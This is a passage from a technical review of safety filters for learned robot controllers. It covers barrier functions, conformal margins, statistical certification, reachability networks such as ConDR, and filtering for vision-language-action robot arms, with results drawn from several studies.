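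The second was to keep the poor model but recompute the margin from the errors of one of those distant policies. This restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. For one altitude constraint, the margin then exceeded the largest change in the barrier that the motors could produce in one step. The third was to fit the model to the distant policy's own data, which gave 96% coverage on other episodes of that policy.

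Together, the tests show that the model was at fault. Recalibration measures the model's errors correctly, but the margin it gives the filter is too large to use.

A single bad data point could also distort the whole model. In one episode the drone's yaw angle passed 180° and the software recorded it as −180°, creating a jump of 6.15 radians in one step. Kushwaha and Biron fixed the problem by treating angles as positions on a circle.

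After these corrections, median coverage on trained policies was 88% to 96% for the quadrotor tasks. For the running robots, it was only 64% on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and 53% on HalfCheetah. The smooth bump functions probably cannot represent the sudden forces of a foot striking the ground.

For these two robots, Kushwaha and Biron also adjusted the margin during training. The margin rises after each step whose error exceeds it and falls after every other step. Each rise is 19 times as large as each fall, so the margin settles where about one step in 20 has an error beyond it. Walker exceeded its speed limit on 31.9% of steps with a fixed margin and 2.4% with the adjusted one. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 72.3% and 0.0%.

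The update rule comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which guarantees an error rate only in the long run. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the same rule to decide when a learned filter should take over from the policy, and calls the result a soft guarantee. The theorem it cites limits how far the average error rate can be from its target after T steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 5%, that limit is 96/T. After 10,000 steps, the average is within one percentage point of the target. After 250 steps, it could be 38 points away, so the rule guarantees little about a single episode.

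Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the shift between policies by adding an allowance for it. Let q be the error limit measured under the current policy and r the current margin. If changing the margin by one unit can change the model's errors by at most κ units, a new margin is large enough when

r(new) ≥ q + κ|r(new) − r|

With q = 2, r = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest such margin is 2.43. The engineer then runs the policy with this margin, measures its errors, and repeats the calculation. κ is hard to find because its theoretical value grows exponentially with episode length.

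The proposed method was tested on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a target coverage of 90%. A margin calibrated only once covered the error in 66.8% of runs, one recomputed without the allowance in 87.2%, and the proposed method's margin in 99.8%. No run with any of the three left the safe set. Low coverage therefore weakens the safety guarantee but does not necessarily lead to collisions.

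Kushwaha and Biron explain that an error larger than the margin matters only if the action barely satisfies the barrier condition. This was the case on at most 3% of steps for their filtered quadrotors, compared with 69% for Walker and 99% for HalfCheetah. The running robots had higher rates because a robot rewarded for running fast stays close to its speed limit.

### Failures with and without the filter

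The main comparison uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Kushwaha and Biron trained five policies per task with the filter and five without, and tested each policy in 50 episodes. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. A limit is "protected" if the filter has a barrier constraint for it. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Episodes breaking a protected limit, no filter | With filter | Steps breaking any limit, no filter | With filter |
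|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 32.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CartPole, following a path | 58.0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D quadrotor, following a path | 39.2 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 2.8 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 3D quadrotor, following a path | 2.0 | 0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Walker | – | – | 87.9 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 98.1 | 0.0 |

The filter barely changed the 3D quadrotor's total violations, because most of its limits had no barrier constraint. For path following, the filter enforced only the altitude floor, and the quadrotor kept breaking its limits on speed, angle and rotation rate. Adding constraints on yaw and pitch reduced the share of steps with a violation from 12.6% to 8.1%. A constraint on forward speed did not hold, and 21% of episodes then broke a protected limit.

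Penalizing violations during training worked better for these limits. Kushwaha and Biron added a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty whose weight rises while violations exceed a set threshold. With the filter and the multiplier together, the 3D quadrotor broke no protected limit, and the share of steps breaking any limit rounded to 0.0%. The reward fell by 2% for hovering and 4% for path following.

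On the quadrotors, policies trained with a penalty or a multiplier but no filter did nearly as well as filtered ones, breaking a protected limit in less than 1% of episodes. On CartPole, they broke one in 1.2% to 9.6% of episodes. The penalty also needed tuning for each task. A tenth of the standard weight left 26% and 56% of CartPole episodes unsafe, while ten times the weight cut the quadrotors' reward by 44% to 61%. With a filter, engineers have to choose barriers and margins instead, but they can at least see which limits the filter protects.

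The running robots are limited only in forward speed, and their results differ greatly depending on whether violations are counted by step or by episode. With the filter, Walker broke the limit on 2.4% of steps, but about 80% of episodes contained a violation. The share of episodes was also 80% when Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off in the same policies. HalfCheetah's rate rounds to 0.0% of steps, yet 28% of its episodes contained a violation. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter had 0.0% of steps over the limit on both robots and earned slightly higher rewards.

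### A quadrotor that is 5% too heavy

Kushwaha and Biron then changed the machines without updating the filter. Under a constant downward force equal to 3% of their weight, the filtered quadrotors still broke no protected limit, while unfiltered SAC policies broke at least one in 18% to 69% of 3D episodes. But when the 3D quadrotor was 5% heavier than normal, it went below its altitude floor in every episode, with or without the filter.

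The motors could vary their thrust only between 90% and 110% of the normal hovering thrust. At full thrust, a drone of normal weight can accelerate upward at 0.98 m/s². One that is 5% heavier can reach only 0.47 m/s², because half of the spare thrust supports the extra weight. To stop a descent of 0.5 m/s, the heavier drone needs 27 cm instead of 13 cm. A filter designed for the normal weight therefore starts to brake too late.

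To test whether the learned model's errors caused the violations, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's physical equations, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier drone still violated the floor constraint in every episode. The only clear improvement was for a hovering drone that was 5% too light, where unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%.

They conclude that the added weight and limited thrust caused the failure, rather than the learned model. This is partly right, but the physical equations also assumed the normal weight and were therefore just as wrong about the heavier drone. In a later test with larger margins, only 0% to 16% of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The drone therefore had enough thrust to stay above the floor in most episodes if the filter acted early enough.

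*Actuation authority* is the largest change in a barrier that the actuators can produce in one step. Kushwaha and Biron divide it by the margin and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning, because the margin then takes up more than half of that authority. An engineer can compute the ratio from the model and the calibration data before any training.

They tested this check on two navigation tasks with a robot that can push itself forward or backward and turn. In both, barrier constraints cover every limit that counts. In the first task, where the robot circles inside a square, the lowest authority ratio was 1.38. The filter prevented every violation, whereas SAC without a filter left the square in every episode. In the second, where the robot runs along a corridor, the ratio was 0.91, and 26% of filtered episodes were unsafe, compared with 67% for unfiltered SAC and 16% for SAC with a Lagrange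 multiplier.

A robot heading for the corridor wall must turn before it can push away. The filter evaluates only the next step, in which turning does not yet move the robot away from the wall. The filter needed slack on 10.6% of steps, and a larger margin only increased the slack. The one-step traffic filters of Xu and colleagues failed for a similar reason, and a filter that predicts a complete manoeuvre would probably help here too. The authority check ranked the two tasks correctly, but its threshold of 2 would have rejected both.

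### Updating the model in flight

A filter could also detect that the drone has become heavier. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter several candidate models with different values for wind, drag and payload. At every step, the software compares each model's recent predictions with the drone's measured motion. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for the model with the smallest error, or for every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest. Measurements from before a sudden change drop out of the comparison within a few steps.

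The test used a simulated 2D quadrotor that carried an unknown payload equal to 30% of its mass through five gates while the wind reversed three times. The bank had 11,341 models, and the comparison used the last 0.1 s. With this method, the drone reached its goal without a collision from all 26 random starting points. Three filters that estimate disturbances continuously succeeded from 62%, 62% and 88% of those points. With a filter designed for the worst case, the drone never collided, but only because it climbed out of the course and did not return.

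The comparison somewhat favours the bank of models, because it included the payload's effect on the motors, while the three estimating filters represented the payload only as an extra force. In all of the estimating filters' collisions, the optimization problem became infeasible near an obstacle, and the software then applied the unfiltered action.

A larger tolerance makes the filter more cautious. In further simulations, the median closest distance to an obstacle grew from 16.7 cm with the single best model to 26.7 cm with the largest tolerance tried.

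AL-Sunni and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, past an obstacle while a fan blew it toward the obstacle. The drone left the safe set in six of eight flights when the filter used a fixed model, and in none with the adaptive filter. A small race car with slippery tyres stayed on the track for six laps with the adaptive model, but crashed when the same controller used a fixed model.

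The guarantee requires the program to be feasible at every step and the retained model not to overestimate safety. The engineer cannot check the second condition during a flight, because a model that predicts recent motion well may still overestimate the safety of the next manoeuvre. Adaptation also does not increase thrust, so a drone that learns its true weight can brake earlier but still stops more slowly than a lighter one.

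### Training that stalls behind a filter

A filter can also prevent a policy from learning. SAC trains a neural network called the *critic* to estimate how much reward will follow an action, and shifts the policy, a second network, toward actions with higher estimates. If the filter runs during training, it may map many nominal actions to the same filtered action, so they all earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

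Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the filter raises every action below 0.1 to exactly 0.1. An accurate critic gives all actions below 0.1 the same value, so training does not favor −0.2 over −0.9. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the critic is flat in the direction the filter pushes the action. With several action variables, the policy can still improve in other directions, but CartPole has only one action variable.

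They found the effect milder when the filter is part of the environment, as here, than when the training algorithm differentiates through the filter. A real critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can give the policy a gradient to follow. Kushwaha and Biron nevertheless saw training stop completely in 4 of 10 CartPole runs. The stalled policies earned rewards between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter changed 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's values varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that trained normally.

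The fix was a correction penalty, here proportional to the square of the filter's change to the action. With the chosen weight of 0.3, the penalty in the example is 0.3 for a nominal action of −0.9 and 0.03 for one of −0.2. The critic's value estimate now rises as the nominal action approaches the permitted ones. All four stalled runs recovered, and the healthy ones were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly.

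Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had used this penalty for another purpose, to discourage policies from relying on the filter. They trained a simulated quadrotor with a predictive safety filter, and 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% without the filter. With a penalty weight of 1, removing the filter after training cut the reward from 214 to 31, while with a weight of 10 the reward stayed at 211. Without the filter, all the policies broke limits again, but those trained with larger penalties did so less often.

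Another possible remedy is to train the critic on the filtered action instead of the nominal one. Kushwaha and Biron tried this together with the penalty, and one of ten CartPole runs still stalled. The policy from that run broke a protected limit in 92% of its episodes. The average reward across the ten runs was 115, which could be mistaken for a moderate loss in every run when only one had collapsed.

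### A certificate from fresh episodes

The margin does not guarantee safety for a trained policy, so Kushwaha and Biron test the finished controller directly. Their test requires only that the episodes be independent, whereas the analytic bounds for walking robots require a limit on the size of disturbances.

The engineer first decides what counts as an unsafe episode and fixes an acceptable risk, a number of episodes and an ordered list of margins. Kushwaha and Biron chose a risk of 5%, 300 episodes, and margins of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the calibrated one. They froze the policy, ran 300 new episodes with the first margin and counted the unsafe ones. The margin passes if a controller with a true risk of exactly 5% would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. For k unsafe episodes out of n, that chance comes from the binomial distribution:

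p = Σ (n choose i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k

If the margin passes, the engineer tests the next one on new episodes. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the certificate applies to the last margin that passed.

With no unsafe episodes, the sum reduces to 0.95^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a certificate at 5% risk requires at least 59 clean episodes. A certificate at 1% risk requires 299, and one at 0.1% requires 2,995. The same formula gives an upper bound on the risk after a clean test. For 100 clean episodes, the bound is the 3% mentioned in the first section, because (1 − r)^100 equals 5% when the true risk r is 2.95%. For AL-Sunni's 26 clean simulated runs, the bound is 11%, and for the eight clean flights it is 31%.

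The minimum of 59 episodes is rarely a good choice, because a controller that fails even once does not pass. A controller with a true risk of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 episodes. With 300 episodes, the test allows eight failures, and the same controller passes more than 99% of the time. A controller with a true risk of 3% also meets the requirement, but it still passes less than half the time.

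Testing several margins does not weaken the certificate, because the procedure can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the engineer instead tested all six and picked any that passed, the chance of a wrong certificate could approach 30%. Running new episodes for each margin also removes the circular dependence that undermines conformal margins, since each margin is tested on the behaviour it produces.

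Kushwaha and Biron applied the test to 80 policies trained with the filter on the six control tasks and the two running robots. They certified 68, including all 40 trained with SAC. The 12 that failed were all trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, and many of them had true risks too close to 5% for the test to certify. In 200 further episodes per policy, no certified policy was unsafe more than 4% of the time.

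All 30 SAC policies for CartPole and the quadrotors passed with a margin of zero. The filter was still necessary on CartPole, where the same policies were unsafe in 15% and 30% of episodes without it. It mattered less on the quadrotors, where at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe without it.

The order of the margins in the list can matter. On CartPole, the largest margin made the constraints incompatible, so every policy failed the first test and the procedure stopped. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second list, starting at the calibrated margin, and certified all 20 policies on new episodes. The second attempt raises the chance of a wrong certificate from 5% to up to 10%.

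The running robots needed margins one to four times the calibrated margin and lost much of their reward as a result. Walker's fell from 2,546 to 318 and HalfCheetah's from 2,710 to 1,878, because the robots stayed safe largely by moving slowly. The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed with a filter added afterwards. Ordinary SAC policies for the running robots passed only with the filter, which cut their average reward from 7,267 to 543. Eight of the ten running policies trained with a penalty passed without any filter, with an average reward of 2,716, so the penalty was clearly the better way to get a certified policy for these robots.

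On the square navigation task, all ten filtered policies passed without a margin. On the corridor task, three of five PPO policies passed and no SAC policy did, even with eight times the calibrated margin.

A certificate applies to one frozen controller, so further training or a margin that continues to adapt invalidates it. It covers only the events that the engineer declared unsafe, so a certified 3D quadrotor may still break its speed limit. It also holds only for the starting states and conditions of the test. Kushwaha and Biron widened those conditions by randomly giving each episode either normal conditions or one of five disturbances, including the extra weight. They certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies this way but no CartPole policy, because a delay of one step made about a third of the CartPole episodes unsafe. All these episodes were simulated. Certifying a real drone at the same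 risk would take at least 59 flights without a failure, or 93 with at most one.

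## Pursuing aircraft and other systems whose barrier is a neural network

Kushwaha and Biron had to learn how their robots move, but they could write down the barriers because an altitude floor or a speed limit is a simple formula. There is no such formula for whether two aircraft on a collision course are safe, which depends on both headings, how sharply each can turn and what the other pilot does next. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* can determine this exactly for small systems, and researchers train neural networks to approximate it for larger ones. In one simulated pursuit, filters using these networks reduced collisions from 18% of runs to between 0% and 9%. Much of the difference between these filters came from whether the network tended to overestimate safety.

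### A game between controller and disturbance

In the reachability game described earlier, the disturbance may be a gust, a modelling error or a hostile pilot. Let g(x) be the clearance at state x, which is zero or negative in a failure. The *value function* V(τ, x) is the smallest clearance over the next τ seconds, starting from x, when the controller plays optimally to keep it large and the disturbance plays optimally to make it small. Where V is positive, the controller can avoid failure for τ seconds whatever the disturbance does. The states where V is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*, from which the disturbance can force a failure within that time.

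The robot approaching a wall at speed s can brake at 5 m/s². If a disturbance pushes it toward the wall at up to 1 m/s², then in the worst case it slows at 4 m/s² and needs s²/8 metres to stop. If p is its distance from the wall and τ is long enough, then V = p − s²/8. At 5 m/s the robot needs 3.1 m to stop, compared with 2.5 m without the disturbance.

Two facts determine V in general. The smallest clearance over a period cannot exceed the clearance at its start, so V ≤ g. Also, having slightly more time is equivalent to moving for a moment and then having the old amount of time left. Unless the present clearance is already the smallest, V therefore changes with τ at the same rate as it changes along the motion:

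∂V/∂τ = H, where H = max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d)

Here d is the disturbance and f gives the machine's motion. The two facts combine into one equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

max(∂V/∂τ − H, V − g) = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

The classical solver stores V at every point of a grid. For two aircraft described by their relative position and heading, a grid with 81 points per variable has 531,441 points. At the same resolution, a quadrotor with 13 state variables would need 6.5 × 10²⁴ points, more than any computer can store.

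### Why the direction of the error matters

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes τ and x and returns V. During training, the software differentiates the network at random points to get the *residual* r = ∂V/∂τ − H, then adjusts the network to bring max(r, V − g) closer to zero. This requires no solved examples.

The residual is never zero everywhere, and its sign determines what kind of mistake the filter makes. Suppose a network learns V = p − s²/16 for the robot at the wall. Its residual is s/2, which is positive, so the network overestimates safety. At 5 m/s, the filter would let the robot come within 1.6 m of the wall before braking, although the robot needs 3.1 m to stop. A network that learns V = p − s²/4 has a residual of −s and underestimates safety. The filter would then brake 6.3 m from the wall, which is earlier than necessary but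 harmless.

DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates of safety equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared DeepReach's values with the exact solution for two versions of a pursuit between aircraft, and found that it overestimated safety at 34% of states in one and 53% in the other. MADR, a later method that also trains on simulated attempts to escape an adversary, overestimated safety at 56% and 47% of states, respectively.

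ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, aims to keep the learned value below the true one. It enforces V ≤ g through the form of the network's output:

V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(τ, x))

N is the raw output of the network, and softplus(y) = ln(1 + e^y) is always positive. V therefore equals g at τ = 0 and is less than g for τ > 0, whatever the network has learned.

The residual has no such construction, so ConDR lowers it during training. The main loss is max(0, r + ε), which is zero once the residual is at or below −ε. The margin ε leaves room for error, since a residual that misses its target by less than ε is still negative.

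This loss alone can be minimised by calling every state unsafe, which is useless. A second loss, the smaller of |r + ε| and g − V, prevents this by requiring at least one of the two conditions to hold almost exactly at each point. A third loss, with a small weight, penalises residuals below −ε.

When Givens and colleagues trained with only the main loss and no margin, the network classified every state as unsafe, yet 35% of runs ended in a collision, about twice the rate without a filter. The filter computes its evasive action from the gradient of V, so it can steer the wrong way even if it always intervenes. Without the output construction, training with the full set of losses still gave a collision rate of 9.0%, compared with 4.6% for DeepReach and zero for the complete method.

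### A proof for the exact solution and a statistic for the network

Let V_ε be the exact solution of the equation with r + ε in place of r. Givens and colleagues prove that

V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true

The upper bound holds because V_ε satisfies r ≤ 0 and V ≤ g everywhere, and any such function is at or below V_true by a standard comparison theorem. For the lower bound, subtracting ετ from V_true lowers ∂V/∂τ by ε and leaves the gradient in x, and therefore H, unchanged. The resulting function satisfies the shifted conditions, so it is at or below V_ε by the same theorem. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, the exact solution never classifies an unsafe state as safe and underestimates the clearance by at most 0.02, compared with a collision distance of 0.25.

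A trained network only approximates the exact solution. If its residual were at most δ at every point, an engineer could restore the guarantee by intervening whenever V ≤ δT, where T is the horizon. But no finite sample can establish a bound at every point. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random points per network and chose δ so that, with 99.9% confidence, the violation stays within δ on 99% of the sampled region. For ConDR, δ was 0.004 for the simplest system and 0.158 for the quadrotor.

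The remaining 1% matters because the comparison theorem requires the inequality to hold everywhere. An error in a small region can affect every state from which the machine may pass through that region, so the 99% does not mean that the filter is right about 99% of states. To estimate a failure probability for the whole system, an engineer would have to test it on fresh episodes, as Kushwaha and Biron did.

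The margin also protects against modelling errors that change H by no more than ε. In simulations with a faster pursuer and a slower evader, collision rates held steady until the relative speed error roughly equalled ε, then rose. With the standard margin, the filter therefore tolerated an error of only about 2%.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Givens and colleagues tested four systems. In Air3D, an evading aircraft flees a pursuer, and the state is their relative position and heading. Air6D is the same game, but the state contains each aircraft's position and heading separately. The other two systems are a group of three cooperating vehicles with nine state variables and a quadrotor that has 13 state variables and must avoid a cylinder. The nominal controller acts as long as V is positive. Otherwise, the filter replaces the nominal action with the best action according to the gradient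 of V, rather than projecting it.

Each method had five trained networks for Air3D and three for the other systems. Each network ran from 400 starting states. The pursuer either turned toward the evader as sharply as it could ("pursuit") or followed the worst-case strategy computed from a DeepReach network ("learned"). The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision and, in brackets, the intervention rate in percent.

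| System | Adversary | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starts verified as safe* | | | | | |
| Air3D | pursuit | 17.8 | 4.6 (5.4) | 9.0 (5.3) | 0.0 (5.5) |
| Air3D | learned | 21.5 | 4.0 (7.4) | 17.2 (7.3) | 0.4 (6.9) |
| Air6D | pursuit | 14.0 | 3.4 (3.8) | 4.8 (3.7) | 2.1 (3.7) |
| Air6D | learned | 16.0 | 9.8 (6.0) | 11.3 (6.0) | 7.8 (6.2) |
| *Unverified starts* | | | | | |
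| Air3D | – | 26.5 | 8.3 (9.4) | 21.9 (9.3) | 4.7 (8.8) |
| Air6D | – | 18.2 | 11.8 (6.9) | 13.2 (7.0) | 9.6 (7.1) |
| Three vehicles | none | 15.5 | 12.6 (5.2) | 12.2 (5.2) | 4.2 (5.2) |
| Quadrotor | none | 8.5 | 8.1 (0.6) | 7.9 (1.2) | 5.2 (1.4) |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every row and usually intervened about as often as the others. With the three vehicles, all the filters intervened on 5.2% of steps, but only ConDR prevented most of the collisions. A designer can make DeepReach or MADR more cautious after training by having the filter intervene at a small positive V. On Air3D, this brought their collisions against the pursuit adversary to zero as well, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

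The Air6D results are harder to explain. ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, yet 7.8% of runs from verified safe starts ended in a collision under the learned adversary. In Air3D, which is physically the same game, the collision rate was 0.4%. The difference may arise because the network gets the sign of V right but its gradient wrong, so the filter intervenes in time but turns the aircraft the wrong way. Givens and colleagues did not test this explanation.

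The exact solution is unknown for the two larger systems, so their starts were unverified and some collisions may have been unavoidable. That could account for part of the quadrotor's 5.2%, but not for the gap between ConDR and the other filters, which ran from the same starts. The nominal controllers were also simple. They kept the aircraft and vehicles going straight ahead and tried to hold the quadrotor's initial velocity and orientation. A learned policy that keeps heading toward a goal could reach the edge of the safe set more often.

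### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

A filter that waits until V reaches zero has no time left to correct for an error in V. The value function can also serve as a barrier, which makes the filter act earlier and change the action less. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact value function, computed without a time limit, is a valid barrier. By definition, the best action keeps V from falling even under the worst disturbance, so it always satisfies the discrete barrier condition. The braking manoeuvre does the same in the traffic filter of Xu and colleagues, but the exact value function gives the largest possible safe set.

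Checking this condition normally requires a model that predicts the next state. Oh and colleagues avoid this by training a network Q(x, u, d), which estimates the smallest clearance, now or later, if the controller takes action u, the disturbance is d and both sides play optimally afterward. The filter looks for an action that keeps Q at or above (1 − η)V under the worst disturbance and is as close as possible to the nominal action. Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so a second network, trained as the opponent, proposes it.

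They tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 N. A trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot failed 84% of the time without a filter, 62% with a filter that switches to a fallback at the last moment, and never with the barrier filter. The switching filter also alternated so rapidly between the two controllers that the robot made little progress.

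Zero failures in 50 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. The test also favoured the barrier filter, because the adversary that pushed the robot was the same network the filter used to predict the push. A different adversary might expose weaknesses that this one did not.

An earlier version of the filter, without the disturbance, assisted human drivers. Princeton University's *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents it as a co-driver in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The nominal controller is the human driver. The filter changes the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as it can, and the screen shows how much it is changing each one. The study had 83 participants. Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track* describes its three groups: one drove without a filter, one with a last-resort switching filter and one with the *Safety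 with Agency* filter.

Drivers with the new filter were significantly safer and more satisfied than unassisted drivers, and they did not feel less in control. The new filter was at least as robust as the last-resort filter and clearly better for comfort, satisfaction and the drivers' sense of control. These advantages matter more when a person is driving than when a policy is, because a person who dislikes a filter can fight it or switch it off. People may also take more risks when a filter is there to catch their mistakes, so the comparison with unassisted drivers measures the combined effect of the filter and any change in the drivers' behaviour.

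### Measuring safety by the effort needed to cause a failure

The usual value function assumes that the disturbance can push at full strength all the time, which makes a filter too cautious when real disturbances are strong but brief. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) replaces clearance with the total disturbance effort needed to cause a failure while the robot follows a fixed backup policy.

Suppose a robot stands 0.5 m from a wall and its backup policy brakes at 5 m/s². A shove will make it hit the wall only if it leaves the robot moving toward the wall at √(2 × 5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 m/s, or faster. If the robot is already approaching at 1 m/s, an extra 1.2 m/s is enough. If it is moving away, the shove has to be stronger than for a robot at rest, even though the clearance is the same.

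If the effort required to cause a failure starts at or above a chosen budget D, the filters provably keep the robot safe against any disturbance whose total effort stays below D, however strong its peaks. The proof covers the exact value of the required effort, not the neural network that approximates it. That network is trained by reinforcement learning against an adversary that tries to cause a failure with the least total effort.

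In a simulated crowd whose members moved faster than the robot, the new filter gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing the course than reachability filters with a fixed disturbance limit. Those filters allowed too many collisions when the limit was low and restricted the robot too much when it was high. In a hardware test by So and colleagues, a Go2 had to visit four waypoints while a small drone kept turning toward it unexpectedly. The new filter had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to its last waypoint within the 30-second time limit.

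### Barriers learned from recordings

Training against an adversary requires a simulator. If engineers have only recordings, a learned barrier is unreliable in states the recordings do not cover, as are the learned models of Kushwaha and Biron.

In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) responded by treating unfamiliar states as unsafe. Their method needs only recordings of safe behaviour. A network learns which actions the demonstrator tends to take in each state. A learned model then predicts where unlikely actions would lead, and the barrier is trained to be negative in those states. Working only from camera images, the filter cut the share of time in collision from 46.7% to 0.3% for a simulated robot in a room and from 81.0% to 1.6% for a car in a corridor.

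The method did much worse in a later comparison. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, used recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour. Their training samples random actions in safe recorded states and lowers the barrier's value at the states the learned model predicts those actions will lead to. Other parts of the loss keep the values of recorded states high. For their image-based navigation task, the table gives the percentage of runs with a collision and, in brackets, the percentage that reached the goal, with 50 runs per entry. Some runs did both.

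| Nominal controller | No filter | Plain neural barrier | Conservative | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all recordings | 36 (98) | 6 (68) | 0 (86) | 14 (96) |
| Imitates safe recordings | 22 (92) | 16 (78) | 0 (94) | 10 (98) |
| Hand-written | – | 20 (34) | 4 (58) | 80 (94) |

When the barrier received the robot's position instead of images, the plain and conservative barriers prevented every collision. With the in-distribution barrier, the robot almost never reached its goal, and it collided in every run that used the hand-written controller. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths lay close together in this task, so an unlikely action often led to a state that another recording had marked as safe. They found the method very sensitive to the threshold for classing an action as unlikely, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap with the other two barriers.

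A learned filter can also make a controller less safe. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, Tabbara and Sibai measured a penalty for speeding, averaged over five policies. The penalty was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the plain barrier and 5.1 with the in-distribution barrier. The conservative barrier lowered it to 0.59, but that barrier also lacks a formal guarantee.

### Training labels that account for braking and steering

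How well a learned barrier works also depends on which states are labelled safe in its training data. If every state outside an obstacle is labelled safe, the network learns the shape of the obstacle but not the distance needed to stop. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) label a state safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres avoids a collision for the next 1.5 seconds. They simulate the manoeuvres with a learned model of a small racing car, including the limits of its motor and steering. This method relabelled 0.3% of the apparently safe states as unsafe at speeds below 1 m/s, and 4.4% at speeds above 4 m/s.

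The filter chooses how fast to change the steering and acceleration instead of setting them directly. The actuator limits are strict, but the barrier conditions have slack. The program therefore always has a solution but does not guarantee the car's safety.

Vamsi and colleagues simulated the car on 200 cluttered track layouts that they had not used for tuning. At 4 m/s, it crashed or left the track in 12 layouts with a conventional planner alone and in none with the filter added. With the filter, the car finished 169 layouts instead of 168 but stalled in 31 instead of 20. Adding a hand-derived high-order barrier to the same planner raised the number of unsafe runs from 12 to 70, because the barrier's formula assumed a simpler car that never skids.

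The learned filter fails in a similar way at higher speeds. At 6 m/s, the front tyres reach the limit of their grip, the estimated effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues suggest a filter that plans several steps ahead. They have not yet tested the method on a real car.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains networks on labels from exact Hamilton–Jacobi solutions for small robot models, then uses them in surroundings that the robot observes as it moves. Like ConDR, the method subtracts a nonnegative correction from the measured clearance, so a network error cannot make the inside of a detected obstacle look safe. In simulations and in experiments with real ground and flying robots, the networks avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods,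 especially when obstacles were moving.

For larger models, the method replaces the grid with a search over sequences of actions. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly and has fixed limits, the best action always lies at a corner of the permitted range, so the search only needs to try the corners. The search provides training data for systems with up to 13 state variables. The protection against network errors still covers only the obstacles the robot has detected.

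## A robot arm driven by a vision-language-action model

A robot arm that puts a banana in a bowl has to touch the banana and the bowl but should avoid the glass beside them, so its filter needs to know which objects are obstacles as well as where they are. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) simulated an arm working near a hazard, an object that was unrelated to the task and often moving. The arm disturbed the hazard in 65.6% of episodes without a filter and in 27.3% with their barrier filter. Better cameras would have prevented few of the remaining collisions, since giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced the rate only from 22.4% to 18.4% in the condition where they tested this.

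The policy in these experiments is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for the arm. Most of the studies below use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It learns mainly by imitating demonstrations, so it learns little about avoiding an obstacle such as a glass if the demonstrations didn't include one.

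Training on safer demonstrations reduces safety violations, but not enough. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5 trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. It violated safety constraints in 52.6% of 900 simulated episodes, compared with 71.1% for the original. Adding a filter cut the rate to 6.1%. The filter uses distance thresholds instead of a barrier function. It predicts where the next few actions will take the gripper and any object it carries, and stops the arm before the first action that would bring either too close to an obstacle.

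### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO benchmark

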